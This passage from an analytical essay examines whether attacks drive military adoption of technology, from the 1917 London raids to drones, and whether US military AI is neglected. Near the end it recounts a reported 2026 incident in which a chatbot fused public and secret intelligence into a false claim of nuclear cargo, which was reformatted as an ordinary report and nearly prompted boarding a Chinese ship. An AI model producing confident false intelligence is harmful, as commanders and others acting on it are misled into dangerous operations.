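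Careers and self-respect partly explain why some pilots disliked drones. In *Technological Identity and Autonomous Systems*, Hallgren (2019), then a trainee naval aviator, wrote that many drone operators felt they had a "second choice" career. He compared pilots who disliked drones with the battleship sailors of the 1940s. After Pearl Harbor, some of those sailors came to accept aircraft by treating them as a new way to exercise sea power, and Hallgren thought the Navy should present drones to pilots in a similar way.

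Ukraine is a better example than the United States of a country adopting a weapon under attack that some of its leaders had dismissed. Senior officials at first resisted FPV drones, and later the drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to defeat jamming, because both looked like low-technology weapons. According to Steckler, this gave Russia an early advantage. Demand from the front then overcame their resistance, since the alternative was to lose more territory. Ukraine and Russia now each produce millions of unmanned systems a year. Even in this case, the drones were adapted from equipment that hobbyists could already buy.

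American purchases have been far smaller. Replicator was supposed to deliver several thousand systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds. Most of these were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so it depended on money from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services also chose what to buy.

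Hegseth's memorandum of July 2025 tried to remove some of these obstacles. It told the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition, rather than as aircraft, and let colonels and Navy captains buy them. It called for every Army squad to have small attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to spend about $1 billion on several hundred thousand small attack drones by early 2028, at a few thousand dollars each. If the factories deliver, the military will have adopted small drones on a large scale, though the two-year total would still be well below Ukraine's annual production.

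The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included about $3.1 billion for defence against drones, compared with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds. In August 2025 Hegseth replaced the joint office set up in 2020 with a new task force that had more power to buy equipment. According to a report that Steckler cites, cheap interceptor drones that had already worked in Ukraine gave American troops some protection during the war with Iran.

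#### Attacks, foreign example or budgets?

The attack on Tower 22 killed three people and wounded more than forty, making it the deadliest drone attack on American troops up to that time. Militias backed by Iran had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since the previous October. If attacks on a country's own troops drive adoption, this one should have had a large effect. It probably helped defences, because the Pentagon extended Replicator to protecting bases eight months later. But the office responsible for defence against drones had existed since 2020, and the deaths do not seem to have sped up the purchase of attack drones.

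Operation Spiderweb had a much greater effect on public discussion. Ukraine said it had hit 41 Russian aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on drones five days later, and Hegseth's memorandum came out within six weeks. The timing is only weak evidence that the attack prompted either document, because the executive order was almost certainly in preparation before the attack, and Hegseth had ordered drones for every Army division a month before it.

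The July memorandum's stated reasons are that drones caused most casualties in Ukraine that year and that America's adversaries were making millions of cheap drones. The example of other countries seems the best explanation for the change in American policy, since Russia and Ukraine had by then spent three years showing what small drones could do. In December 2025 the Pentagon's command for the Middle East announced a squadron of low-cost attack drones modelled on an enemy design, the Iranian Shahed.

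Budgets and buying rules explain the pace of adoption. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh showed the value of drones in 2020, and the war in Ukraine had shown it on a much larger scale by 2023. American leaders recognized this and announced the Replicator drone program, but the purchasing system delivered a fraction of what they had asked for.

Steckler expects a war with a country as strong as China would remove most of the remaining obstacles, because political leaders would find the money and officers would accept the risks. He doubts this would happen in time. Mass production would need substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes do not yet exist. The forces would also have to change their training, supply and doctrine to use the drones well. The US Navy faced the same problem with its carriers in December 1941. Small drones take much less time to build than carriers, but factories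 still need the parts to build them.

### Comparing the cases

In each case, the quickest changes were to authority and organisation. Bergquist had Hawaii's air-warning centre working about a week after Pearl Harbor. London had a single air-defence commander within a month of the July raid, and the CIA got permission to fire missiles even faster. New equipment took far longer unless someone had already developed it. The Harpoon took almost ten years after the *Eilat*, and the Phalanx about thirteen.

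These cases offer evidence on whether military change comes mainly from civilian leaders or from inside the services, a question on which Posen and Rosen disagree. Civilians did much of the pushing for change after the attacks. Lloyd George appointed Smuts, Nitze ordered the missile study and Bush settled the argument over the Predator. But they were promoting equipment that officers and engineers had developed earlier, often with little support. An attack seems to give civilian leaders the power to overrule a service, but that power is useful only if someone in the service or in industry has equipment ready for them to choose.

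The founding of the RAF is the closest example of an attack forcing a change, but the change was organisational. Ukraine's adoption of FPV drones is the best example involving a weapon, although it resulted from a long war rather than a single attack. The table compares all the cases, including Pearl Harbor, on the five questions.

| Case | Did it work when leaders refused it? | Who refused what? | Was adoption under way? | What did the attack change? | Would it have come anyway? |
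|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1917 | Aircraft worked; a separate air force was untried | The Army and Navy resisted a single air service | Aircraft, yes; a single service, only as a series of weak boards | Air defence within weeks, and a new service within nine months | Possibly after the war, against stronger opposition |
| *Eilat*, 1967 | Yes; the Soviet Union was already exporting the Styx | American carrier admirals resisted anti-ship missiles for surface ships | Yes; Gabriel, Harpoon and Sea Sparrow had all begun | The Harpoon's main target, and the urgency of missile defence | Very likely, within a few years |
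| Armed Predator, 2001 | Partly; it could hit a tank but not yet a moving vehicle | The CIA and Pentagon would not settle cost or authority | Yes; the Air Force had tested it in February 2001 | Permission to use it, within 26 days | Probably, perhaps from spring 2002 |
| Small drones, 2020–2026 | Yes, by 2022 at the latest | The US Army kept drones in a minor role; some Ukrainian leaders doubted FPVs | In the US, slowly; in Ukraine, on a small scale | In Ukraine, mass production; in the US, mainly defences for bases | In the US, yes, through foreign example; in Ukraine, much later |
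| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Carriers yes, though they were vulnerable; heavy bombers yes | The General Staff resisted the B-17; the General Board rejected light carriers | Yes; seven fleet carriers in service and eleven on order | Entry into the war, full war production, and priority for carriers over battleships | Almost certainly by the mid-1940s |

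## How often do militaries change without being attacked, or fail to change after an attack?

People cite the attacks on London, the *Eilat*, the World Trade Center and Pearl Harbor because some military changed after each one. A list chosen that way can't show whether attacks make militaries adopt technology. Testing that also requires cases of militaries that were not attacked and militaries that did not adopt new technology.

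| | Adopted | Did not adopt, delayed or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | The Royal Air Force, 1918; the armed Predator, 2001 | American coastal convoys, early 1942 |
| Not attacked | British radar, 1935–39; American carriers, 1927–41 | The US Navy's rigid airships |

People who tell the Billy Mitchell story consider only cases where a military was attacked and then changed. Pearl Harbor isn't a good example even of that, because the Navy already had seven fleet carriers when it was attacked.

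True accounts of militaries that adopted a technology after an attack are not enough to show that attacks make adoption more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that historians know of 20 such militaries. If another 20 were attacked and did not adopt the technology, the rate of adoption after an attack is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. Now suppose that 50 out of 100 militaries that were not attacked also adopted it. Their rate is also 50 per cent, so there is no sign that the attacks made a difference.

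Scholars of military innovation have a similar problem, because they tend to study successes. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, questions their usual assumption that innovation makes a force more effective, and cites a 2006 survey of the field by Adam Grissom, which found that "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations". Stephen Rosen left mistaken innovations out of *Winning the Next War* because he could find no clear American examples. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, tested their ideas on Israel, North Vietnam and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay. They acknowledge that all three cases were successes and that three are too few.

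Hindsight makes this worse. Murray (2002) warns in *Two Lectures* that historians who work backwards from an event such as Midway can easily pick out the decisions that led to it. They tend to leave out the arguments, the accidents and the alternatives that seemed just as sensible to officers at the time.

### British radar

Britain started work on Chain Home, the first operational network of radar stations, more than four years before the Second World War:

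| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1935 | A committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, holds its first meeting. |
| February 1935 | Robert Watson-Watt shows near Daventry that a bomber reflects enough radio energy for a receiver to detect it. |
| December 1935 | The Treasury approves money for the first five stations. |
| July 1936 | The RAF creates Fighter Command under Hugh Dowding. |
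| August 1937 | The government approves a chain of twenty stations. |
| April 1939 | The stations begin a continuous watch. |
| July 1940 | The Battle of Britain begins. |

Fear of an attack drove the work. Germany was rearming, and in 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, had told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". RAF exercises in the summer of 1934 suggested he was right. That year an Air Ministry official, A. P. Rowe, read the files on air defence and warned that Britain would probably lose the next war unless scientists found something new.

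Historians differ on who deserves the credit for Britain's integrated air defence system. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* dates serious innovation from the decision to put Fighter Command ahead of Bomber Command, and calls Tizard and Dowding pivotal. But radar research was well under way before Fighter Command existed, and the government did not clearly favour fighters over bombers until the end of 1937. The early experiments were cheap enough for the RAF to fund without giving up any bombers, which must have made them easier to approve.

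Cortes (2026), in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, studies what happened when the RAF let civilian scientists into matters that were not strictly technical. One example is the trials Tizard arranged at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London. From 1936, before the radar was ready, controllers there practised steering fighters towards bombers whose positions they knew by other means. By 1940 the RAF had a tested way of getting radar readings to pilots, which US forces in Hawaii lacked in December 1941.

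Whether Britain adopted radar without being attacked is debatable. German bombers had hit London in 1917, and Fighter Command inherited ideas from the defences that Britain set up afterwards. But Britain funded radar without being bombed again. If the 1917 raids count as the cause, the gap between attack and adoption was eighteen years, and by that standard almost any European military of the 1930s could count as attacked.

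### Convoys in 1917 and 1942

A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together, protected by warships. Navies had used convoys for centuries, so admirals in the world wars had to decide whether to adopt an old method against a new weapon, the submarine.

On 1 February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. The British Admiralty already escorted troopships, but it resisted convoys for ordinary trade. It thought merchant captains could not keep formation, a group of ships made a bigger target, and there were far too few escorts. The Admiralty had padded its published figures with small coastal vessels, so they showed about 2,500 ships arriving in British ports each week. Commander Reginald Henderson, a junior officer, checked with the Ministry of Shipping and found that fewer than 150 of these were ocean-going, a number the Navy could protect.

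In April the Germans sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and at the end of the month the Admiralty agreed to a trial of convoys. Prime Minister Lloyd George later claimed to have forced the decision, but the naval staff had recommended convoys before he visited the Admiralty on 30 April. Submarines sank fewer than 1% of the ships that sailed in ocean convoys, partly because a convoy was almost as hard to find in the open sea as a single ship.

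No single attack had changed the Admiralty's mind. It took three months of heavy losses and a corrected set of figures.

The US Navy took part in these convoys. William Sims, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and later argued for carriers from the Naval War College, was one of the strongest supporters of convoys. The Navy began escorting convoys again in the North Atlantic in September 1941. Yet when German submarines reached the American coast in January 1942, merchant ships were still sailing alone, often silhouetted at night against the lights of seaside towns. The Navy did not start regular convoys along the East Coast until mid-May. By the end of June, submarines had sunk nearly 400 ships in waters the Navy was supposed to protect.

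Ernest King, by then the head of the Navy, believed in convoys. But he was short of escorts, and many of those he had were guarding troopships or fighting in the Pacific. The Navy also held that a weakly escorted convoy was worse than no convoy, while British experience suggested that it was safer than ships sailing alone. The shortage of escorts does not excuse the months it took to turn off the coastal lights.

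This happened within weeks of Pearl Harbor, when the public and Congress would have given the Navy almost anything it asked for. But the Navy was still short of escorts, and the argument about how to use them was still unsettled.

Britain remembered more of the lesson and started convoys within days of going to war in 1939, but neither country had prepared well. The book that contains *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period* has a chapter called "Innovation ignored" on how Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with submarines between the wars. Two of those three countries had suffered heavily from submarines in the previous war.

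Murray suggests that one reason experience of this kind fades is that armies hardly ever study their last war, despite the cliché that they always prepare for it. He knows of only two major efforts to examine the lessons of the First World War, one at Pershing's headquarters and one in Germany. The German army set up 57 committees, and its chief told them to ask what new situations had arisen, how well prewar ideas had dealt with them, what guidelines had come out of the new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved. The answers helped the Germans develop the tactics they used in 1940. But the committees studied only the fighting, and Murray thinks Germany then repeated nearly all its strategic mistakes.

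### The Navy's airships

William Moffett wanted airships for scouting, so the Navy bought two huge ones from Goodyear, the *Akron* and the *Macon*. Each carried several small aeroplanes in a hangar inside its hull, and the pilots took off and returned using a trapeze underneath. Moffett expected the airships to search far more ocean in a day than a cruiser could.

The plan had some merit because the fleet badly needed long-range scouts and aeroplanes of about 1930 could not fly far enough. But airships were large, slow and easy to see, and in exercises in 1934 umpires repeatedly ruled that fighters had shot the *Macon* down. Weather was the greater danger, and by the time the *Macon* crashed off California in February 1935, two years after the *Akron* crashed, storms and gusts had wrecked three of the four rigid airships the Navy had operated.

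Supporters wanted replacements and argued that the Navy had never learned to use airships properly. They said the airship should have stayed out of sight while its aeroplanes did the searching. The Navy never built another airship, and it was right not to, because the Catalina flying boat, which first flew in March 1935, would be a better scout. The Navy could buy dozens of Catalinas for the price of one airship and spread the risk.

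Hindsight can make even this decision look like neglect. On 7 December 1941 no American aircraft was searching north of Oahu, and an airship could have stayed there for days. An airship enthusiast could tell a story much like Mitchell's, with a prophet (Moffett), an ignored warning and thousands of deaths. That story would leave out the crashes and the flying boats the Navy already had, which could have searched the north.

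### Three theories and the American carrier

Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, follows Grissom in dividing the field into four schools, which each explain change by a different source: relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or culture. Barry Posen is the best-known member of the civilian school, and Rosen belongs to the school of rivalry within a service. Michael Horowitz asks why some countries adopt an innovation and others don't.

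In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, first published in 1984, Posen (2014) uses theories of organisations and the balance of power to explain British, French and German doctrine between the wars. He argues that militaries are naturally conservative because change threatens their budgets and routines, and that they innovate after a defeat or when a growing threat alarms civilian leaders enough to intervene. Those leaders usually need help from officers whom Griffin calls "mavericks".

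Rosen argues that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation. As Isaacson and colleagues summarise his argument, senior officers with a new idea of future war have to create career paths that let younger officers who share it rise, which can take a generation.

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, says that most assessments of international security overlook military innovations or their spread. He argues that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits will spread among rich countries, while a cheap one that requires a new kind of organisation may spread mainly among young groups with few established habits. Few will adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive.

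| Theory | What it leads one to expect of the American carrier |
|---|---|
| Posen | Little progress while the country felt safe, then rapid growth under civilian pressure as Japan and Germany became more dangerous |
| Rosen | Steady progress in peacetime, led by senior officers and tied to promotion |
| Horowitz | Adoption by the United States and very few others, because carriers were costly and hard to use |

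Posen is right about funding, since the largest increases came from Roosevelt and Congress between 1938 and 1940, and Murray dates the Navy's full-scale rearmament from 1938. But Joseph Reeves worked out how to operate forty aircraft from the *Langley* in the 1920s, when the Navy had not lost a war, faced no urgent threat, and had no politician telling him to do it.

Rosen explains those years much better. He looks for evidence like the war games at Newport and Moffett's path to promotion. Murray goes further, saying that the Navy created its carrier doctrine before it had an operational carrier. That overstates the Navy's progress if doctrine includes operating several carriers together, which the Navy was still working out in 1943, but the main ideas did come before the ships. The weakness in Rosen's explanation is that Moffett needed outside help. It took an act of Congress to reserve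 carrier command for aviators, and treaties and budgets set the number of carriers they could command.

Horowitz's list of countries is about right, since only the United States, Britain and Japan had carrier fleets in 1941. France had one slow carrier, and Germany never finished the one it launched. His emphasis on organisation also fits Britain, which had the ships and the experience but had given the aircraft to a different service. He says less about timing, and cost cannot fully explain why some countries went without carriers. Italy built new battleships in the 1930s but no carriers, because its leaders expected airfields on land to cover the Mediterranean. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) continued a dispute with him about the spread of suicide bombing, which they explain by the tactical incentives a group faces. The same objection applies to carriers,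 since a navy that does not need to fight far from home has little reason to buy them.

Rivalry between services was also part of the reason. Mitchell's attempt to take over naval aviation gave the admirals a strong reason to show they were looking after it themselves.

Rosen best explains how the Navy learned to use carriers, Posen why it got so many after 1938, and Horowitz why so few other navies had them. All three theories can explain the American carrier without an attack. Posen's most easily allows for one, because an attack can be both a defeat and a reason for civilians to intervene. Isaacson and colleagues are more cautious, calling recent failure only "possibly" a sign that a military will innovate.

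### When innovation makes a force worse

The Mitchell story encourages the view that faster adoption is always safer. Kuo's work is the most direct answer to it. He argues that innovation is most likely to do harm when a military has taken on more commitments while its resources have shrunk. As *Military Magic*, his dissertation, describes it, leaders then gamble on a radical new capability and cut older ones to pay for it. The damage comes about in stages:

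1. Officers doubt that they can carry out their missions with the forces they have.
2. They become receptive to anyone who promises to do much more for much less.
3. They interpret uncertain trials generously, hurry the testing and dismiss reasonable objections.
4. They let the older capabilities run down.
5. In war, the new capability cannot do everything alone, the enemy exploits what is missing, and the troops have to relearn the older methods.

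Kuo's main example is the British army's use of tanks. After the First World War, the British Empire grew from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, while the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in about two years. He writes that the army's budget fell by a further 25 per cent between 1922 and 1925 and did not reach its lowest point until 1932.

As a solution, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known British writers on tanks, proposed forces made up almost entirely of tanks. These would drive deep into the enemy's rear while the infantry and artillery played "the part of interested spectators". They claimed that one of their new divisions would be worth at least four existing ones in a major war, and more in a small one. Fuller also thought tanks could disperse rioters with gas.

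In 1927 and 1928 the army tested the idea with the world's first fully mechanised combat brigade. The brigade failed to meet its exercise objectives, and critics pointed out that tanks broke down often and were vulnerable to anti-tank guns without infantry and artillery support. The reformers treated the results as support for their ideas, and the army built them into its organisation and doctrine.

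In North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942, the British began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery than the Germans and Italians, but they often lost. Their armoured brigades fought with very little help from the rest of the army. The Germans had better anti-tank guns, but Kuo thinks the British could have overcome these with their stronger field artillery if they had used it with their tanks. At El Alamein, late in 1942, the British won by supporting their armour with heavy artillery fire and infantry attacks, much as they had in 1918.

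The older account of British tanks is much like the Mitchell story. Liddell Hart himself spread the view that conservative generals had suppressed a few far-sighted advocates of armoured warfare, and that Britain suffered for it in the war. Historians accepted this until the 1980s, when they began to find that the interwar army had been quite keen on mechanisation. The German army that beat the British still moved mostly on foot and by horse and rail. Its tanks were effective because it combined them with infantry, artillery and radios.

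Kuo's argument has limits. He chose the British case because the outcome was bad, so it can't show how often innovation does harm. He says the German army only illustrates what a healthier process looks like. Other things hurt the British in the desert, such as the decision to send troops to Greece in 1941. He does answer those who credit Erwin Rommel, the German commander: Rommel was in charge for most of the period, so his presence does not explain why the British eventually did better.

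His other cases are American. *Military Magic* compares how the Navy and the Air Force prepared for strategic air warfare after 1945 and then performed in Korea, where the main need was for aircraft to support American ground troops. It also looks at the Army's pentomic division of the 1950s. The Army designed it for nuclear battlefields, with five self-contained battle groups, and replaced it within a few years with the more conventional ROAD division.

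The American bomber force of the Second World War seems to belong on this list too. Murray says the Army airmen's doctrine had become dogma, so they had to learn the same lessons several times, and many men died as a result. Between the wars they had convinced themselves that heavy bombers could defend themselves in daylight without fighters. On 14 October 1943 they sent 291 bombers to Schweinfurt in Germany, mostly without escort, and lost 60. Rosen may have been too lenient when he looked for a clear case of bad American innovation.

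Mitchell's programme looks a lot like the proposals Kuo warns about, since it promised a cheap substitute for battleships when budgets were falling. If Congress had accepted all of it, the United States would have relied on level bombers that almost never hit a moving ship.

The Navy's slower approach avoided that. Officers argued about carriers for twenty years, tested them in exercises and kept the battleships. Kuo sees such resistance as useful because it forces reformers to prove their case, but that doesn't justify every delay. The General Staff opposed the B-17 when it already flew well, and having more of them would have let airmen learn before the war what the bomber could and could not do.

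Kuo's theory is about peacetime, and it does not quite imply that an attack leads to reckless adoption. An attack like Pearl Harbor adds to a military's commitments, but it also brings in money, so the military can buy the new weapon and keep the old ones. The danger after an attack is acting too quickly, as in the founding of the RAF.

### How common is it?

Nobody can give a reliable percentage. Militaries often adopt technology without an attack, because they buy new equipment all the time and rarely suffer a surprise attack. The United States adopted nuclear submarines, spy satellites and stealth aircraft although no enemy had used them against it. These examples don't show whether an attack makes adoption more likely. That depends on how the rates in the two rows of the table compare.

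A rough count is possible for Israel. Isaacson and colleagues describe how its forces came to favour paratroops in the early 1950s, fighter-bombers later that decade, tanks in the 1960s, static defence in the early 1970s, and combined infantry, tanks and artillery from the mid-1970s. They regard all but static defence as innovations, which makes four. Only the last came soon after a major surprise attack, by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. If the cross-border raids of the early 1950s also count as attacks, the total could be two out of four. Israel was under threat throughout and is hardly a typical country.

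A proper dataset would list every technology that a military seriously considered, including those it rejected. It would also need the date of each decision, a rule for how large and how recent an attack must be to count, and a judgement of whether the technology worked at the time. No such dataset seems to exist. Posen, Rosen and Kuo each rely on a few detailed cases, and the statistics that scholars have compiled mostly record which countries acquired a weapon and when. Those statistics can show how aircraft carriers spread, but they omit most refusals. The refusals that proved sensible are the hardest to find because no disaster followed for anyone to investigate.

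## Is military AI being neglected today?

Some people who want the US military to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster cite the history of air power and radar. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, treats the aircraft carrier as a peacetime success to imitate, while Frederick "Trey" Coleman, an executive at a defence contractor, treats the radar station at Opana as a failure to avoid. Coleman's argument, unlike Daniels's, holds only if the military has AI that works and isn't making proper use of it.

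### Two arguments from history

Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, calls carrier aviation a "revolution in military affairs", the scholarly term for a change in technology, organisation and ways of fighting that upsets the existing pattern of war. He thinks the US Navy managed this change because it had a specific enemy in mind. American strategists had identified Japan as the main rival in the Pacific as early as 1905, so the Navy could plan for a particular war. It tested its ideas in war games, then in exercises at sea called the Fleet Problems, and analysed the results rigorously. Moffett then made flying a route to high command.

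Daniels wants the Pentagon to do something similar with AI by planning for a conflict with China, running exercises that reflect how unreliable new tools may be, and winning over senior officers with evidence. He adds that the Navy was also lucky to have Moffett and lucky at Midway.

This is better history than the Mitchell story because it mostly covers what officers did before anyone attacked them, but it oversimplifies in places. The Fleet Problems had not turned the carrier into an independent attacking force by 1939. Daniels also says that the United States produced ninety carriers in 1942 and 1943, but most of those must have been small escort carriers, since only sixteen new fleet and light carriers had entered service by the end of 1943.

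He is careful about the limits of the comparison:

- The carrier changed one kind of warfare by displacing one kind of ship. AI has uses in navigation, image analysis, translation, planning and much else, so Daniels expects several separate changes.
- Moffett ran naval aviation from inside the Navy. The Pentagon's lead office for AI sits above the services, which will have to develop most of the military uses themselves.
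- Companies and universities do the leading work on AI, and the Pentagon's way of buying things has trouble keeping up with them.

Coleman (2026), in *The Next Opana Point*, makes the simpler argument that AI today is like radar in 1941, a promising technology that people do not yet fully trust. He is a retired Air Force colonel and the chief product officer of Raft, which published the article on its own website. The radar at Opana worked, he writes, and the failure was "in the trust". He imagines an AI system detecting the first signs of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and asks whether officers would believe it. He therefore wants the military to give its operators experimental AI tools now, and commanders to make clear that using AI is not optional.

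Coleman's advice may be right, but he has a commercial interest in it, since a contractor stands to gain if the military buys more AI. His warning against tying the Pentagon to one supplier's closed system is sensible, but following it would also benefit most of that supplier's competitors.

But his account of Opana is wrong on the point that matters most to his argument. Lieutenant Tyler accepted that the radar had detected aircraft but assumed they were American, and trusting the equipment more would not have corrected that mistake.

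### How much AI the US military already uses

The Pentagon's leaders are not resisting AI as the General Staff resisted the B-17. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Steckler quotes his prediction that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and his order that the department become an "AI-first" force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised to match the AI industry's speed at a wartime pace, according to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026). Coleman himself writes that the Pentagon is "racing toward adoption".

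The most widely used product is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, which produces text and other material on request. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people used it in five months. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million users by June 2026. That is about half of the department's roughly 3 million military and civilian staff.

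Most of them probably don't use it much. The department counted "tens of millions" of prompts in those five months, or roughly 15 to 75 per person, which is at most one every two days. Some of the work is fairly routine, such as the reports to Congress in Hale's title.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, has had a more direct effect on fighting. Maven has been in development since 2017 and for most of that time relied on computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. More recently, Palantir has added large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. These models include Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran.

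Steckler reports an intelligence official's figures for how many targets the military could process in a day:

| Method | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Before computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 |
| With Claude added to Maven | 5,000 |

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. In March, retired admiral Mark Montgomery said in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. That rate may have held for a few days, but it can't have held for all 38.

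If the official's figure of 5,000 is right, the system could process almost fifteen times as many targets as American forces hit. Finding targets no longer limited the bombing. Steckler points out that the strikes still failed to bring strategic success, and compares them to the heavy American bombing of Vietnam. But the outcome of the war is a poor test of whether the military neglected AI, because a force can adopt a technology thoroughly and use it in a campaign that achieves little.

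Spending on AI is hard to measure because much of it is part of other programmes. The Pentagon's budget request for autonomous systems only partly overlaps with AI spending. The department has been adding suppliers. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made agreements in May.

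### Buying AI and integrating it

Buying a technology is only part of adopting it. The Pentagon has bought AI, and Hegseth has put it at the centre of the department's plans, but training and changes to how units and offices work are much further behind. Hegseth acknowledged in his strategy that becoming "AI-first" takes more than adding AI to the way people already work.

Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, industry and testing. He finds that most military AI today consists of narrow tools that help people process information for intelligence, targeting and supply. He doubts that other uses will follow quickly, citing the Army's physical fitness test. The Army began work on a new test in 2013, made one official in 2022, and replaced it in 2025 after logistical problems and pressure from Congress. He argues that changing how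 the Army fights will take longer than the twelve years it spent changing a fitness test.

AI systems learn from data, and the military often has too little that is usable. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme said the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. A Navy technology officer said the service was capturing only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produced.

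Computing power is another constraint, especially on small drones. The best object-recognition software that can run on a small device performs about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory version. A larger computer would help but would need a bigger battery and a more expensive aircraft.

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with people and procedures. An analyst can now get a list of possible connections from a machine within seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to check the sources and a superior to approve the report. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* concludes that giving analysts the tool is fairly easy, but redesigning the work around it is much harder. The agencies are still deciding how analysts should cite AI and how much they should trust its answers.

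People who can judge the results are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the LA Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it, according to The Decoder. So the Pentagon let the profession that checks targets shrink before it greatly increased the number of targets it can process.

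The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is also short of staff. It took on the job in 2022 but had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, takes the figure from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Some reforms may make integration harder. The Pentagon has abolished its slow formal process for defining what new equipment must do, and has put individual executives in charge of whole groups of programmes. Steckler expects this to speed up decisions, but he worries that companies will no longer know what to build and that officials will skip checks. The department also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025.

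In November, the journalist Mitchell (2026), who shares the airman's name, wrote in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some of the services' early results with AI "haven’t lived up to the hype". One would expect such results if the buying has outpaced everything else. They could also mean that some of the tools are not very good, in which case better integration would not help.

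### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN that September. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* sets out CNN's account in detail:

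1. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications. Its answer, which was false, was that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the answer into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
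4. Commanders took it for an ordinary report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

The story depends on four anonymous sources who spoke to one outlet, CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going.

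The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the incident. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* cites an official who said the department does not comment on particular intelligence reports or alleged operations and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer estimate.

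A human analyst could also have misread a cargo manifest, though a source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The second use of AI is more worrying. A tentative answer from a chatbot looks like something to check, but after AI had put it into the usual format, commanders could not tell from its appearance how little work lay behind it.

Someone caught the error in time, but only once aircraft were in the air. Better rules might have exposed it sooner. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that parts of the government use different AI systems with different safety standards, and that officials said there was no single standard for checking the results. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources knew of comparable errors before this one.

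Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the Pentagon, which they accuse of treating rules for AI as obstacles to adopting it. Their letter also mentions press reports that an AI targeting system used outdated map data in an American strike at Minab, in Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, so blaming AI for the Minab strike would be premature.

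If CNN's account is accurate, the incident was nearly the reverse of Opana. In 1941 an officer wrongly dismissed a correct radar reading as harmless, while in 2026 officers prepared to act on incorrect output from a machine. Coleman's advice to trust new tools would have made the 2026 incident worse. In both cases the military needed someone who could quickly identify the ship or aircraft.

### How AI differs from carriers and bombers

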